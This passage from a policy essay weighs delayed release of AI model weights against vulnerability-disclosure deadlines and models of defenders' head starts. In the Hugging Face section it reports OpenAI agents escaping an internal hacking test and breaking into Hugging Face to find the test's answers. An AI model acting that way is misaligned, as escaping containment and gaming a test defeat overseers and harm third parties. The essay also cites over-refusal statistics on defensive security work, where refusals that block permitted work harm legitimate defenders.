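A rival with hosted access to a closed model can train its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on it heavily. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, 佘 (2026) replies that Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro even after American companies had strengthened their defences, and that K3's main advances lay in its architecture. This is fair evidence that Chinese models don't owe everything to distillation. Distillation may still contribute a lot, since Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training K3, and any developer could reuse outputs it had collected earlier. If distillation matters, today's lag is short partly because closed developers sell access, and open models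 would take longer to catch up with a model that stayed inside its company.

A downloadable substitute is also of limited use to someone who can't run it. K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 estimate that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* apparently mistakes this estimate for the general lag between open and closed models, which it gives as six months to a year.

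Renting avoids most of the hardware problem. AISI calculated that one long hacking run cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A withheld frontier model would usually need large machines too. Hardware requirements are therefore better evidence of who could use either model than of whether a delay withholds anything.

Public benchmarks may overstate the ability of open models in particular. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. The model scored 75% on a well-known public test of software repairs, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, but only 42% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*,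 suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 in a similar way, somewhat reducing its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but government tests of K3 are consistent with his suspicion.

By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models at hacking. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for this unevenness. That is plausible because hosted models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer useful outputs to copy.

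### Which delays would bind now?

A delay binds only while it withholds something people can't get elsewhere. If the clock starts at public launch, a three-month delay on a leading model's weights would currently bind for most or all of its term. A six-month delay would often still be running after a general substitute became available, as it would have with Fable 5.1, but for hacking it might bind for the full six months. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the hacking lag was six to seven months, at the top of AISI's range.

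A one-year delay would outlast even the eight-month lag CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 by four months, and a two-year delay would outlast it by sixteen. During those extra months, the developer would mostly be withholding one particular model from people who could download another with similar general abilities. Models with an unusual strength are the exception. AISI warns that GLM-5.2's results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If a model like those were delayed for a year, people might have no open equivalent at any point in that year.

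These lengths also depend on which developers keep publishing. If only American open models had been available, users on 3 December would have been 177 days behind the frontier instead of 93. A delay rule that covered Moonshot as well as Anthropic would therefore lengthen the lag, and longer delays would start to have an effect. If the rule covered only American developers, K3.1 Pro would remain available for download, and a six-month delay on Fable 5.1 would still have lost much of its effect after 64 days.

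## What do disclosure deadlines in software security show?

Software security has much older rules for secrets that others may soon discover. A vulnerability is a flaw that attackers can exploit, so revealing its details is dangerous until the software's maker fixes the flaw. Researchers who find vulnerabilities usually keep the details private for a fixed period and then publish them. They have done this thousands of times, so there is far more evidence about their deadlines than about delayed AI releases.

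### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web server. In what security researchers call coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she privately reports the flaw to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) and names the date on which she will publish. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and distributes a fix, called a patch. She then publishes the technical details, often after a further wait so that users can install the patch. If there is no patch by the date she named, she publishes anyway.

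The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which mediates between researchers and vendors, announced in October 2000 that it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that deadline, but allows earlier publication when attackers are already using a flaw and later publication when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the 45 days run from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay publication by ignoring the message.

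Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when flaws were published. Google Project Zero (2019) argues for a 90-day deadline because many fixes under that arrangement took over six months and some never came. From 2021, if the vendor shipped a patch within the 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install it. A vendor that promised a patch within two weeks after the deadline could get a 14-day extension. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days.

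A patch often has to pass through several companies before it reaches users. The maker of a phone's graphics chip may fix the driver promptly, but the phone's owner stays exposed until the phone manufacturer includes the fix in an update. Project Zero therefore began a trial of early notice in July 2025 (Willis 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Manufacturers further down the chain then know to ask for the patch.

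CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about who besides the vendor should see a vulnerability report before it is made public. CERT/CC may share it with trusted experts, its own sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero refuses requests for early access by default, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Anyone designing a period of early access to an AI model for defenders would face the same problems.

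### The case for a deadline in the middle

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the deadline as a way to influence the vendor. In their model, a planner acting for society sets how long the vulnerability stays secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of users' losses, so it tends to patch later than is best for society. The threat of publication makes delay more expensive for the vendor because publication increases those losses.

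A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. While the flaw is secret, users lose $1,000 a day to attackers who found it independently. If the details become public before there is a patch, the losses rise to $10,000 a day. A faster patch costs the vendor more. Delivering it in *t* days costs $3.6 million/*t*, or $60,000 if it takes 60 days. The vendor bears a fifth of users' losses, through complaints and lost sales, and everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released.

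On day *t*, waiting one more day to release a patch saves the vendor about $3.6 million/*t*². That saving exceeds the users' daily loss of $1,000 until day 60, so day 60 is the best day for a patch. Without a deadline, the vendor compares the saving with its own $200 share of the daily loss and waits until day 134. After publication, the vendor's share rises to $2,000 a day, so it finishes by day 42.

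| Deadline | Patch arrives | Days public without a patch | Patch cost plus users' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Day 42 | 22 | $329,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 0 | $120,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 0 | $130,000 |
| None | Day 134 | 0 | $161,000 |

The vendor uses all the time it gets under the 60-day and 90-day deadlines. A 20-day deadline is much worse than none, because the vendor cannot profitably work that fast and users are exposed for three weeks. A short deadline would do less damage if losses jumped less after publication. The right length therefore depends on how fast attackers find flaws on their own, how much publication helps them, and how quickly the vendor can respond.

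### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

The main empirical test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, to examine how vendors' patching changed once a flaw became public. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if an unpatched flaw had a 2% chance of being patched on a given day while secret, that chance would rise to almost 5% after publication. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

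This is good evidence that publication makes vendors fix flaws faster, but the timing of disclosure was not randomized, so the flaws that became public early may be ones that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway. The study also measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work by threatening publication.

Project Zero's records provide more evidence about the threat of disclosure. Between February 2015 and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws under its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 (80%) during the 14-day grace period. The other 60, about 3% of the total, became public without a patch. The high rate of fixes during the grace period suggests that vendors were working to the deadline, although they could get the extra time only by promising a patch.

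Vendors quickly learned that Project Zero would enforce its 90-day deadline. Google (2015) found that 85% of the first 154 flaws fixed were fixed within the deadline, rising to 95% among those reported and fixed after 1 October 2014. This comparison makes the later group look better than it was, because it excludes flaws still awaiting a fix. Project Zero also has no control group. Some vendors prioritized its reports over equally serious ones without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

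By July 2025 Google had granted exceptions to its disclosure deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in computer processors. The deadline probably got much of its force from how rare exceptions were, which gave vendors little reason to expect Google to back down. People waiting for xAI to publish Grok 3 had more reason to doubt that xAI would follow through.

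### AI has shortened the deadlines

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its 90-plus-30 rule. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whatever the vendor has done. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The new policy removes most special cases, including the grace period, and Project Zero will no longer decide whether a flaw counts as fixed before publishing.

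Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. The deadline had been the conventional 90 days. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, it is 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest.

| Policy | Deadline without a patch | If a patch comes early | Usual extension |
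|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No fixed wait | Case by case |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch | 14 days |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Details still come at the deadline | None |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | Full details about 30 days after the patch | 14 days |

So far, Project Zero's new rule is stricter for only some vendors. If a vendor ships a patch on day 10, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 40, so users have longer to install it. If the vendor ships on day 85, users have 5 days to install the patch before the details come out, instead of 30.

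Both organisations give rediscovery as a reason for shortening the wait. When one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users for less time. VulnCheck, a security company, found that someone had already patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's records before Anthropic reported them. Other people do therefore find the same flaws, but 18 cases are too few to tell much about how often attackers do.

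AI also makes it easier to learn about a flaw from its patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and Silvanovich considers it reasonable to assume that a working attack can follow almost immediately. This undermines the case for the old 30-day wait, since withholding the written details no longer hides much. It also weakens Project Zero's earlier argument that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helped attackers because turning a report into a working attack took so much skill.

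AI therefore increases the harm from both secrecy and early publication. In the invented example, suppose attackers find flaws faster, so that users lose $4,000 a day during the secret period. The best day for a patch then moves from day 60 to day 30. But if patching costs the same as before, and losses after publication stay at $10,000 a day, the vendor still needs until day 42, so a 30-day deadline leaves users exposed to a published, unpatched flaw for 12 days. If AI also cuts the cost of a patch to a quarter of what it was, the vendor meets the 30-day deadline. The case for shorter deadlines depends partly on AI helping vendors to patch faster.

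Vendors told Project Zero that abruptly shortening the disclosure deadline could leave users with public flaws that had not been fixed, or lead some vendors to give up on the deadline altogether, so the team chose to shorten it gradually. Anthropic moved faster but kept more discretion. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows further adjustments for unusually complex repairs.

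### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's largest use of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 around Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. All of them could use Mythos to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

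The first group had the model for eight weeks before Anthropic announced a wider programme. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly had access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

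In October, six months after launch, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) let any qualifying security team apply for one of three levels of access to several models, including the newer Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members moved to the level with the fewest safeguards. The lowest level, Defense Access, is much more restricted than its name might suggest. In a test reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), safeguards at that level blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 46 of 50 hacking tasks, while those at the next level blocked none.

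These changes widened access to Mythos Preview but set no date for ending the restrictions. Anthropic never promised to publish the model's weights, and at launch it had no plan to offer the model to the general public even as a hosted service. The model was under vetted access, and delayed disclosure applied only to the flaws it found. Partners were also initially under confidentiality agreements. In May Anthropic let them publish their findings, as IT Pro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported.

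An update of 22 May, also titled Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. By October, Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws, based on a survey of only some partners.

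Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves some of its early figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
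| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The 12% understates how many reports eventually lead to a patch, because many of the reports were recent. But 1,596 of the flaws had been reported by 22 May, at least 164 days before 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. By comparison, vendors took no more than 104 days to fix 97% of the flaws that Project Zero reported to them.

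The comparison is somewhat unfair to the maintainers. By late May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted reports at maintainers' request, and some were probably false alarms. The comparison also leaves out some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Project Zero sends fewer and more carefully checked reports, often to companies with paid security teams. Even so, the gap is large, and several open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

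Outside critics give a bleaker account. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. He also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among 7,349 entries. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed as low severity. One project can't establish a general error rate, and Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. But they count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't think it needs fixing.

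Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its 90-day disclosure deadline did not solve the problem either. By November, some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being publicly disclosed, and Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Publishing the flaws on time might have put users at risk when the maintainers were already overloaded. But maintainers who have seen one deadline pass have less reason to believe the next, and the new 30-day limit will be much harder for them to meet than the old one.

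Anthropic lets others check some of what it withholds. For each finding, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal the text. When the details come out, anyone can recalculate the code and see whether Anthropic has changed them. The hash doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing, and the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records.

Anthropic also held back details of a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that billions of devices use. An attacker could use the flaw to forge security certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. A patch existed by the time of the May update, and Anthropic outlined the flaw but postponed its full technical analysis for some weeks. This short delay worked because the error was in one program. A weakness in a cryptographic standard takes much longer to repair,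 since every product that uses the standard may have to change. Anthropic's policy therefore lets it agree to a longer schedule for flaws that require a new specification.

### A capability has no single patch

Publishing a model's weights makes this problem worse. Suppose Larkfield's unreleased model finds 40 flaws in hospital software. The supplier can patch all 40 before Larkfield publishes the weights, and hospitals that install the patches will be safer. But attackers can still use the published model to look for new flaws in the supplier's next version or in another company's product.

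A deadline also puts pressure on different parties in the two cases. A researcher's deadline pressures the vendor, which wants more time and can repair the flaw. A deadline on weights mostly pressures Larkfield, which would lose its lead, while much of the defensive work falls to hospitals, banks and software suppliers that Larkfield doesn't control and that might even benefit if the date were missed. And if Larkfield sets its own deadline, nobody has the role of Project Zero, whose warnings are credible because it can publish without the vendor's consent.

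Security researchers also have long experience with deadlines for disclosing flaws. Project Zero could adjust its policy after hundreds of reports, and a mistake usually affected one product. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and it can't withdraw published weights if the first deadline turns out to be too short.

The comparison fits test results better. A sequence of prompts that defeats Larkfield's safeguards is much like an ordinary software flaw, because Larkfield can fix the weakness on its own servers within a few weeks and then publish the method.

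## When does withholding weights give defenders a head start?

While Larkfield withholds its model's weights, hospitals and their software suppliers can prepare for attackers who will eventually use the model. The delay helps only if hospitals finish preparing before attackers get the model or a substitute. Some attackers may find a substitute before the hospitals are ready.

### What defenders have to do with the time

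The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She doubts that governments can keep a dangerous capability from spreading indefinitely, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls so quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which by one estimate took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. A rule about any model that can help a novice hack a power grid would therefore have to cover more people every year, while a rule about the most capable models of the day only has to cover a few large developers. Toner expects the first kind of rule to become more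 invasive and less effective as it covers more people.

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean anything that reduces the harm from a capability without changing who has it. They distinguish three kinds, illustrated in the table using attacks on hospitals.

| Kind | What it makes less likely or less severe | Examples | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempts to attack | Detecting intruders early, prosecuting them across borders | Governments and police |
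| Defence | Successful attacks | Finding and patching flaws, sharing warnings | Software suppliers and hospital security teams |
| Remedy | Lasting damage after an attack | Backup power, rehearsed repairs, compensation | Hospitals, cities and governments |

Much of this work doesn't require the withheld model. A hospital can test its backup generators without any AI, and Toner stresses that a buffer is useful for much more than using good AI to counter bad AI. To defend against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field.

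Societies usually adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result, and they note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend staged release partly because it gives everyone else more time to adapt.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, think restricting access can gain defenders a few months at most. They would therefore put the effort into protecting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defences now. They suspect governments neglect this work because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. If they are right, a government could easily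 impose a delay and then fail to use it to strengthen these defences.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can postpone wide availability, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. She warns that neither may be enough if AI advances very fast, and she has little hope that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

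### Whom does restriction delay?

Commey's model compares four options for a laboratory with a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the weights and lets only approved or monitored people use the AI model. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the AI model immediately and the public gets the weights on a set date. The other two options are to publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards such as trained refusals or with minimal restrictions.

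Whether withholding weights gives defenders a head start depends on three groups outside the laboratory. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state's hacking unit, can try to get similar capabilities by stealing weights, imitating a hosted model or waiting for a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers lack these options and become dangerous mainly when a capable model is free and easy to get. The third group is the many defenders who don't get early access, such as small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers.

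While access to the weights is restricted, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate λS and excluded defenders find one at a rate λD, both measured per year. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so a λS of 3 means an average wait of four months for adversaries. Rates for independent routes add, so if adversaries could also steal the weights at a rate of 1 per year, λS would be 4 and their average wait would fall to three months.

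The chance that a group has found a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Commey's illustrative starting values for λ are 0.95 for adversaries (λS) and 0.70 for defenders (λD). After a year of restriction, adversaries would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both groups' chance of access to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Restriction therefore reduces defenders' access more than adversaries' access.

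The same is true over the whole future if later years are discounted at rate ρ. Under restriction, the expected discounted time that a group has the capability is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which increases with λ. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more of this time than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD.

This calculation does not yet justify release, because it leaves out opportunistic attackers. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute while the weights are restricted, so release gives them almost the full capability. Adversaries may also get more out of a model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, λS is 2 and λD is 0.5, so release raises the chance of having access after a year by 14 percentage points for adversaries and 61 for defenders. But if adversaries can do five times as much with the model, they gain 0.68 units of capability and defenders gain 0.61.

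Faster substitution does make release look better, but only up to a limit. In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of releasing the weights over controlling access is

Advantage = *A* + *K* × λS/(λS + ρ)

*A* is the advantage if adversaries had no other route to the capability, and *K* is the discounted harm they would do if they had it from the first day. If *A* is −2, *K* is 3 and ρ is 0.35, release becomes the better policy once λS exceeds 0.7, which means an average wait of less than about 17 months. If opportunistic misuse were bad enough to make *A* −4, no value of λS would make release better, because the fraction never reaches 1.

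### The chance of deploying in time

Selected defenders can use a defender-first window well only if they have working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey calculates the chance of this as

P = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

Here τ is the length of the window in years, and μ is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders turn access into deployed protection. If μ is 2, they take six months on average. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

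Suppose the defenders are slow, with a μ of 0.5 (two years on average), and the adversaries are fast, with a λS of 4. A one-year window gives 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.11, so defenders would still fail almost nine times in ten despite a year of exclusive access.

Suppose that μ is 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average, and that λS is 3, so adversaries wait four months on average, which is near the short end of recent estimates of the open-closed lag. With a six-month window, the chance that defenders finish first is 2.5/5.5 × (1 − e^(−2.75)), or about 0.43. Adversaries finish first in 51% of cases, and in the other 6% the window closes before either side is ready. A longer window can help only in that last 6%, so no window raises the defenders' chance above about 0.45.

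Other changes would improve the defenders' chances much more. Doubling their speed would raise the chance that they finish in time, given a six-month window, from 43% to 61%. Halving λS, for instance with better security against theft and fewer open releases, would raise it to 54%. If defenders could start six months before the window opened, the chance would be about 84%. This supports Toner's case for early forecasts, although defenders can start early only on work that doesn't need the new model.

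Nobody has measured μ for such a window, but two figures give a rough idea. *The Oracle's Gambit* uses an industry average of 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw, which implies a μ of about 5.8. The open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports were much slower. As far as Anthropic knew, they had fixed at most 39% of the flaws in the early reports after 164 days, which implies a μ of no more than about 1.1.

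| Case | μ | λS | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defenders, fast adversaries | 0.5 | 4 | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Open-source maintainers | 1.1 | 3 | 17% | 23% | 26% | 27% |
| Commey's μ, four-month lag | 2.5 | 3 | 34% | 43% | 45% | 45% |
| Software companies | 5.8 | 3 | 59% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| Commey's starting values | 2.5 | 0.95 | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |

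With a four-month lag, which defenders get early access matters far more than whether they get it for six months or a year. Software companies would do better with three months than open-source maintainers would with any length of time. The type of defence matters too. If a universal flu vaccine took five years to develop on average, its chance of arriving first would be about 6% at best. Screening DNA orders would presumably take less time to set up, so it would have a better chance.

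*The Oracle's Gambit* uses a different simulation model and reaches a more optimistic result. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Because attackers have fewer steps to complete, giving both sides a better AI model mostly makes attacks come sooner. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the modelled frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders ended up only slightly better off. Giving the new model to defenders first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which model replaced which. For Mythos Preview, the paper suggests a head start of about 168 days.

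That result depends on adversaries staying a full generation behind until the window closes. With a λS of 3, the chance that they would go 168 days without a substitute is 25%. The estimates of how much each AI model speeds up attack and defence are also uncertain, since they came from language models role-playing as security experts. The comparison shows fairly convincingly why defenders need a lead over attackers, but it assumes that a laboratory can preserve one.

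Some early evidence comes from firms given early access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and that the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, although the number exploited didn't change.

### Which policy wins most often?

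Commey considers more than whether a head start succeeds. Each policy's score is its benefits to users, minus the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for irreversible damage. Commey calculated these scores for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges, then repeated the calculations with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Best in the main ranges | Best in the wider ranges |
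|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Open weights with safeguards scored highest in 893 of the 2,048 combinations, or 43.6%. This share would be the probability that the policy is best only if every combination were equally likely to describe the real world, and nobody has evidence for that. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the policies compare. Controlled access came almost level with the leading policy when the ranges were widened, and its share fell to 7.7% when they were narrowed.

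How the results change with each input is more useful. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Adversaries' speed had a smaller effect. Controlled access won 25.3% of the time when adversaries were in the slowest quarter relative to defenders, and 12.9% when they were in the fastest. So the number of amateurs a release would help probably matters more than whether sophisticated adversaries can find a substitute, at least within these ranges.

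Safeguards did well even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them, because amateurs often won't bother to. In the starting values, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. If they prevented much less misuse or reduced the model's usefulness much more, minimally restricted weights would win more often.

The simulations favour openness by assuming that minimally restricted weights bring the largest general benefit, followed by safeguarded weights, the defender-first window and controlled access. They vary the size of these differences but not their order. Controlled access won 6.5% of the time when the differences were largest and 31.5% when they were smallest. Someone who expects a well-run hosted service to offer most of the benefits of open weights would have good reason to distrust the main result.

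Many of the defender-first window's wins were also narrow. It led by less than 0.01 units in 118 of its 642 wins, or nearly a fifth, while the typical margin between the best two policies was 0.227. A small error in any input could change which policy wins in those close cases.

Larkfield would not choose a policy by these scores, because it earns money from hosted access whether or not the restriction protects anyone. Commey warns that a laboratory may therefore restrict more than is good for society. A company can also restrict too little when it publishes weights to undercut a competitor and leaves others to bear the harm from misuse.

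### Hugging Face and the excluded defenders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first gave the log to leading hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

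The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The job took hours instead of the usual days, and the attackers' data, including references to stolen credentials, stayed inside the company.

The attacking agents were not similarly hindered by safeguards. OpenAI (2026) found that they were its own models, which had escaped from an internal hacking test to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test, and one was a prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack.

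The incident is a good example of restrictions hindering defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but still good enough for this job, so delaying the release of each new model's weights by a few months would have left Hugging Face with a usable tool, though a permanent ban on open weights at that level might not have. The incident therefore doesn't show that OpenAI should have published its newest weights. As Commey notes, nobody ran a matched test to see how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

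Hugging Face was also unusual in having the hardware and engineers to run a large model at short notice. A small hospital under attack would probably have been unable to get around the refusals.

Models had refused requests of this kind before. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. When students said they had permission, the models refused 21.8% of their requests. Removing the statements of permission from the refused requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as suspicious. These figures count vague answers as refusals, and current models may behave differently.

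Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but it did not conclude that developers should remove the safeguards on hosted models. Commey adds that the defenders' model needn't be public, and that developers could instead offer identified responders an emergency mode with strict logging.

OpenAI has since moved towards approving defenders in advance. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) conceded that the company's safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work" and introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, covers incident response. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman advises security teams to get this approval and practise with the tools before they need them. This should help organisations that know about the programme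 and can pass its checks, but the small defenders that most need help are probably the least likely to apply.

### Uneven rates, partial access and permanent harm

Commey's formula assumes that adversaries who haven't yet found a substitute have the same chance of finding one each month. With a λS of 3, that chance is 22%. Real substitutes tend to appear all at once, when a company such as Moonshot publishes a new model. Suppose one arrives exactly four months into a six-month window. If the defenders' time is still random, with an average of 4.8 months, their chance of finishing first rises from 43% to 57%. But if the defenders also take exactly 4.8 months, the substitute always arrives before they finish.

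The averages are the same in all three cases, so the average lag and average repair time aren't enough to predict whether a window will work. Reality probably lies somewhere between these cases. Patching always takes some minimum time because companies have to test a fix before they ship it. Some users also always install it late.

A new open model also reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey's basic model treats their searches as independent. Which side gets a head start then depends on who can put the weights to use first. An extension of Commey's model adds the time each side needs to put the weights to effective use. With the other inputs at their starting values, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders need less time than sophisticated adversaries. That seems unlikely for a small hospital facing a state's hackers, and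 more plausible for a large software company.

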